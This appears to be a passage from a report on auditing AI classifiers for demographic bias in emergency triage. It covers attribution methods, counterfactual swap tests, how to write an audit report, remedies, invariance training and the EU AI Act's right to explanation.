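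### Sensitivity to demographic concepts

Toker and colleagues also used their texts to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. Their score is the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

| Concept and dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned models | Built into the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race, violence | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.35–0.69 | 0.48 |
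| Gender, violence | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.74–1.31 | 1.27 |
| Age, violence | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.51–1.05 | 1.15 |
| Race, job applicants | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.52–0.74 | 0.64 |
| Gender, job applicants | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.36–0.43 | 0.37 |
| Age, job applicants | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.91 |
| Headache, disease | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.40–0.53 | – |
| General weakness, disease | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.38–0.51 | – |

The two prompted models mostly responded less to race, gender and age than the fine-tuned ones did. Toker and colleagues suspect that safety training made them less sensitive to demographic concepts. That may be part of the reason, but both models also responded less to headache and general weakness, and there is no reason safety training would suppress those. A simpler explanation is that the prompted models never saw the training data and so could not learn the effects built into it. A clear exception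 is GPT-4o's response to race in the violence data, which was larger than any other model's and larger than the effect in the data.

### Finding candidates for a swap

Attribution's greatest strength in an audit is that it covers the whole input, whereas a swap can test only an attribute that someone has thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An auditor planning a list of swaps would be unlikely to include that word.

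Sundararajan and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find an odd cue in a model that predicts what kind of answer a question requires. The name "charles" pushed the model towards predicting a yes-or-no answer. In a triage model, a similar search might find a doctor's name or an abbreviation that only one hospital uses.

High scores like these only identify candidate phrases, which can then be tested by editing the text. LLM Analyzer, a tool by Cheng and colleagues, combines scoring and editing. It removes or replaces phrases, runs the resulting texts through the model, and computes SHAP scores from the outputs. The user can then group the same texts by whether they contain certain phrases, which would immediately reveal the two redundant housing phrases. In one of their scenarios, a developer sees high scores for the parts of an application that reveal gender, then changes those parts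 to see whether the hiring recommendation changes.

Attribution can also guide a search for edits that flip the answer. In *FITCF*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) identified important words in news articles and film reviews with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients or plain gradients, then asked a language model to rewrite the text around them. Letting the language model choose the words itself was unreliable, since Llama3-8B listed words that were not in the text for 64.5% of the news articles. When Qwen2.5-72B rewrote news articles around words it had chosen itself, 21.5% of the classifications flipped. Using words chosen by attribution alone made little difference (17% to 25%), but adding examples of successful rewrites raised the rate to between 39% and 77%. The attribution scores came from a separate BERT classifier, so they suggested useful places to edit but did not explain the language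 model's own decisions.

Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, avoid attribution methods because, by their estimate, these require 100 to 1,000 model calls per classification. They instead ask a model to name the words that mattered most, with or without showing it a minimally edited review that it had classified differently. They check the answer by masking those words and having the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. On short film reviews, replacing the word GPT-4o named as most important flipped 62% of classifications without the edited review and 69% with it. On shorter product reviews, the rate was 69% either way. Each figure comes from 100 reviews, so the modest gain on film reviews could be chance.

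### SHAP against a model's own explanation

AlMarri and colleagues used SHAP to check language models' statements about their own loan predictions. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B estimated the probability that borrowers from the lending platform LendingClub would repay, and the researchers computed SHAP scores for 250 of the predictions. They also asked each model whether a given feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. In all three models' answers, a high debt-to-income ratio counted against the borrower. For Gemma, however, the SHAP scores suggested that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

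This is at least as much a warning about the comparison as about the model's explanation, though AlMarri and colleagues treat it as the latter. The models' explanations described each feature in general, not its role in a particular prediction, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that SHAP cannot establish which way the output would move if a feature changed. Raising the debt ratio in the same 250 applications and running Gemma again would have tested the claim directly with 500 runs, compared with about 110,000 for the SHAP scores.

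The loan data also contain a real case of redundancy, because LendingClub gives each loan a grade from A to G and a sub-grade, such as B3, that includes the grade. A conventional model trained on the data relied mainly on the sub-grade (average SHAP score 0.062, against 0.013 for the grade), while Gemma relied more on the grade (0.079 against 0.046). Changing only the grade would make the application contradictory, so an analyst has to change both together. The SHAP scores help here by showing that both features matter.

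### Choosing a method

Cheng and colleagues sort questions about a single prediction by what the user wants to know, such as why the model made it or how to get a different one. The table extends their approach to the questions that come up in an audit.

| Question | Suitable method | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would the output change if "man" became "woman"? | Attribute swap with control edits | Tests only the chosen attribute and wording |
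| Which words or features might matter? | LIME, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, then edits | High scores are only candidates, and low scores do not rule a feature out |
| How much does each feature add, compared with a stated reference case? | Shapley values with that case as the baseline | Another reference case gives other scores |
| Does the model use any of several related cues? | Remove or change them separately and together | The number of combinations grows quickly |
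| What is the smallest change that would give another class? | Search for a minimal edit, as Wachter and colleagues do | An edit that leaves race alone does not show that race is irrelevant |
| Which parts of the text are enough to keep the same class? | Hold them fixed and vary the rest | The result holds only for the variations tried |
| What is the total effect of an attribute, including its consequences? | A causal model with rewritten texts, or matched real texts | The answer depends on the assumed causes |
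| Is the model's own explanation right? | Predict the effect of a new edit from the explanation, then run it | SHAP scores are not a reliable answer key |

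## Reporting a shift and deciding what to do about it

The people who act on an audit usually did not run it, so the report has to contain enough for them to check the result. Published audits often leave out details needed for this. Readers of Lee and colleagues' triage study, for example, have to infer from the averages how many patients each model's results cover.

### What a report must contain

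The report should include the exact edits, or the word list or prompt that produced them. "We changed the patient's sex" is too vague, because it could refer to a pronoun, a label or a first name. The report should also state where the probabilities came from, the exact model release and the dates of the runs. For sampled answers, it should include the temperature and the number of runs.

The report should describe the control edits in as much detail as the swaps. For each effect, it should give the size, direction and confidence interval, and the number of decisions that changed at the threshold the hospital uses. It should also list the untested attributes, since readers may otherwise assume that a classifier that passed on one attribute passed on all of them.

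The entry below uses invented numbers. The classifier sends a patient straight to a doctor if p, the combined probability of ESI levels 1 and 2, is at least 0.40.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Release 2.3, unchanged during the test, run on 3 and 4 November 2026 |
| Probabilities | Classification head, one run per text, no sampling |
| Notes | 600 adult chest-pain notes from one hospital, half about men (24 others dropped, reasons listed) |
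| Edit | "man" and "woman" exchanged with their pronouns, in both directions; the notes contain no names |
| Control edit | One paraphrase per note with the same share of changed words, checked by two nurses |
| Standard set in advance | Average shift in p within ±0.02 |
| Average shift, man to woman | −0.041 (95% interval, −0.052 to −0.030); log-odds −0.21 (−0.27 to −0.15) |
| Paraphrase, averaged with the same signs | +0.003 (−0.006 to +0.012) |
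| Decisions at 0.40 | Only the man reaches the threshold in 31 pairs, only the woman in 7; net 4.0 points against women (2.0 to 6.0) |
| Result | Fails the standard |
| Not tested | Race, age, housing, names, dialect, other complaints, combinations of attributes |

The analyst should also publish the probabilities for every pair, withholding the notes if privacy requires it. A hospital with a different threshold, such as 0.20, could then recount the changed decisions. The report should list every comparison the analyst ran, including those that found nothing.

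### Setting the standard before the test

Whether a shift is acceptable depends on what the attribute ought to do to the decision. As with equivalence margins, clinicians should settle this before they see any results. For chest pain, they might agree on the following:

| Edit | Acceptable shift in p | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "White" to "Black" | −0.02 to +0.02 | Race should not change the urgency of these symptoms |
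| "man" to "woman" | −0.02 to +0.02 | A missed heart attack is as dangerous for a woman |
| Age 25 to age 75 | At least +0.15 | The older patient is at much greater risk |

A model with no shift would pass on race and sex but fail on age. The standard for sex is the most debatable. A hospital could reasonably allow a wider range to reflect the lower rate of heart attacks among middle-aged women.

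Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, sorted pairs of prompts in a similar way before training a model on them. They called a pair "invariant" if both versions should get the same answer, "dependent" if the two versions need different answers, and "agnostic" if either approach is reasonable. They made 1,144 pairs from a collection of health questions by changing race or gender, and 77% were invariant, 8% dependent and 15% agnostic. With the third label, an auditor doesn't have to force every doubtful case into a pass or a fail. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable judgments about when demographic information should matter.

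The same dispute arose in kidney medicine over the formula for estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how well the kidneys filter blood. For decades, laboratories automatically adjusted the score upwards for Black patients. Two people with the same age, sex and laboratory results could therefore have different scores, as a specialist explains in the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *Why eGFR-reporting change helps tackle kidney disease inequities*. Swapping the race attribute produced a nonzero shift, which the formula's designers had included on purpose. Because a higher score means healthier kidneys, the adjustment could delay a Black patient's placement on the transplant list.

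A joint task force of two kidney organisations concluded that such equations should not use race. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that transplant rates rose after a national policy corrected the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had disadvantaged. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and pharmacy organisations called for race-free scores in medication decisions as well.

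The main objection to removing race from clinical tools is that it could make them less precise and so worsen care. DiMe, a digital-medicine society, replies that a tool should use the most relevant clinical and social factors instead of simply deleting race. This is a good rule for classifiers too. Evidence that an attribute improves predictions does not justify a shift if the attribute only stands in for something the hospital could measure directly. A shift is easier to justify for age than for race, because a triage nurse has no quick measurement that could replace age.

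### Removing the attribute, moving the threshold or adding review

Suppose the hospital in the model entry decides that its classifier's response to sex is unacceptable. The simplest remedy is to delete "man", "woman" and the pronouns before the classifier reads the note. Those words can then have no effect, so the classifier will always pass the original swap test. The hospital should therefore check whether other parts of the note still reveal the patient's sex and affect the result. It should also measure accuracy again, because sex matters for some complaints. For example, a woman with abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy.

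Another option keeps the note intact. The hospital runs both versions and averages their probabilities:

p̄(x) = ½ [ p(x) + p(x′) ].

Swapping the sex only exchanges the two terms, so the shift is exactly zero. The method doubles the number of runs and, like deletion, covers only the words on the list.

Lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 for everyone would catch more emergencies among both sexes, but it would not reduce the shift. The classifier would still miss emergencies in women whose probability the shift lowers to just below 0.30.

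A separate threshold for women could offset the average effect. A threshold of 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41, and subtracting 0.21 gives −0.62, a probability of about 0.35. But the classifier does not lower every woman's log-odds by 0.21, so a threshold of 0.35 would overcorrect for some and undercorrect for others. Using separate thresholds would also openly treat patients differently by sex, which the hospital might have to justify legally.

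Human review makes the most sense for cases near the threshold. A nurse could look at every patient with a probability between 0.30 and 0.50, which would also catch notes where a harmless rewording changes the decision. The hospital could instead run both versions of each note and ask for a review whenever the decisions differ. In the model entry, this would send 38 of 600 patients to a nurse.

The nurse should read the note before seeing the model's answer, because seeing the answer first might sway their judgment. The hospital should also record the nurses' decisions by patient group, because nurses can have the same bias as the model. It should test whichever remedy it chooses on the whole system that produces the final decision, because *Disparity Laundering* found that removing race at the last step of a team's discussion left the effect almost unchanged.

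### Training for invariance

A hospital that controls the model can train the dependence away. For a classifier, the simplest method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ |z(xᵢ) − z(xᵢ′)|.

Here yᵢ is the correct class and z the logit of the class of interest. The first sum rewards correct answers, and the second penalises any difference in z between the original and the swapped text. A larger λ gives a smaller shift but may reduce accuracy. Garg and colleagues used a penalty of this kind on their toxicity classifier. The trainer should apply it only to pairs that ought to have the same logit, or the model will also learn to ignore age where it matters.

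In October 2026, Demir and colleagues published a study of a harder case, models that write free text. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model (the *reward model*) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers found that this process can itself create a demographic bias.

To see why, they gave a reward model identical answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender. Its scores were higher for the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and for the "male" prompt in 74%. A constant bonus does not affect their training method, GRPO, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored relatively better under the prompt they were written for. Training therefore rewards the model being trained for tailoring its answers to the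 person's race or gender, even when neither is relevant.

Demir and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with four objectives that link the two prompts, x and x′:

- *Response Matching* penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts.
- *Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts and averages the scores. It does not penalise the gap between them, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 beats one with 5 and 5.
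- *Reward Expectation Matching* minimises ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts. Its weakness is that the reward model may use a different scale for each prompt.
- *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* removes this problem by comparing both sets of answers under the same prompt.

If r is the reward, y and y′ are answers to x and x′, and τ exchanges the demographic words in an answer, the last objective minimises

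½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )².

For example, under the prompt about a woman, answers written for her should score as well on average as answers written for a man in which "he" has been changed to "she".

The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on conversations that didn't mention people, then trained it on invariant pairs for 1,000 steps. Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but also more biased. By the end, the model trained this way had the largest gap between groups on DiscrimEval's yes/no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions where both groups deserve equal treatment. All four alternatives kept most of the gain in helpfulness and slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it.

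Three other language models, serving as judges, rated the free-text answers from Transformed Reward Expectation Matching the best, but this does not show that it is the best method for a classifier. The DiscrimEval gap is the result closest to a probability shift, because it is a difference in log-odds between groups. Response Matching did well on forced choices like DiscrimEval's, even though its free-text answers still differed between groups.

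Another experiment is more worrying for triage, where a model has to ignore race but still respond to age. Demir and colleagues trained on a mixture of invariant and dependent examples, and applied the new objectives only to the invariant ones. The DiscrimEval gap ended up the same as under ordinary GRPO. The model trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching also correctly answered fewer of the questions that require different treatment, although its free-text answers to dependent prompts remained good. Training a model to ignore an attribute only where it is irrelevant therefore remains unsolved for forced choices, at least for a model of this size.

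### Why a trained model needs fresh edits

A model can learn to pass the swaps in its training data and still treat groups differently. Suppose nurses rated Black patients 0.40 of a level less urgent than equally ill White patients. The two groups are the same size, and a phrase with no medical meaning appears in the notes of 80% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. A linear model fitted to these records would attribute the whole 0.40 difference to the word "Black" and give the phrase no weight.

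Now the hospital trains the model to give the same score when "Black" becomes "White". The best remaining fit uses the phrase instead, with a weight of

0.40 × [ P(Black | phrase) − P(Black | no phrase) ] = 0.40 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24.

The swap test gives a shift of exactly zero, but the classifier still rates Black patients 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.14 of a level less urgent on average, about a third of the original bias. The training penalty never acts on the phrase because the phrase is the same in both versions of every pair.

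Demir and colleagues' method has this limitation because their τ swaps "black" with "white" and male words with female ones but leaves names and indirect cues unchanged. They chose fixed rules because having a language model rewrite every answer during training would have taken a lot of compute and could have introduced demographic changes of its own.

After a model is trained for invariance, the hospital should test it with new kinds of edits as well as new notes. If the training swapped labels, the test should vary names, dialect and suspected proxies, with new control edits for each. Someone outside the training team should write these edits and keep them private, because once developers train on them, passing the test no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar cues.

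### What patients and regulators can ask for

In the European Union, a patient may have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026), the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, a list that includes emergency triage systems and several police uses. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it, or where EU or national law makes an exception.

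Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change.

Article 86 probably has little effect in practice before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market before the rules in Chapter III apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would exempt every triage system now in use. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's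 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the rules for Annex III systems under 2 December 2027 but does not mention Article 86, so a court may have to settle the question.

A probability shift alone would not satisfy Article 86. Suppose the woman with chest tightness asks why she was assigned level 3, and the hospital replies only that changing "woman" to "man" raises the probability of level 2 by 0.09. She would not learn whether a nurse reviewed the model's answer or which symptoms counted. An average over 600 other patients would tell her even less about her own case. It would be better for the hospital to tell her that the model gave level 3 a slightly higher probability than level 2, that the nurse accepted this, and that the absence of known heart disease was a main reason. The hospital should check that last claim by editing her note.

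The shift could still be an important part of the explanation. Under the recital that Springlex (2024) reproduces, an explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A woman who learns that the word "man" would have put her in level 2 has a reason to complain of discrimination. But Article 86 does not expressly require anyone to run a swap test.

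Data protection law offers some support for explanations of this kind. In a 2025 case about an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that telling a person how far different personal data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 of the EU AI Act may have limited practical effect because data protection law already provides a similar right.

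Public bodies that enforce equality law can request more information than patients can. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the national market surveillance authority for documents created or kept under the AI Act. The authority must obtain these from the developer or the hospital where necessary. An audit report with the exact edits and the results for every pair would let such a body repeat the test.

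Testing for proxies often requires real data on patients' race or health, which EU law normally protects strictly. The new Article 4a allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Swap tests on invented notes are therefore a sensible first step. If the auditor records which proxies those tests could have missed, the developer will have a stronger case for using real records.
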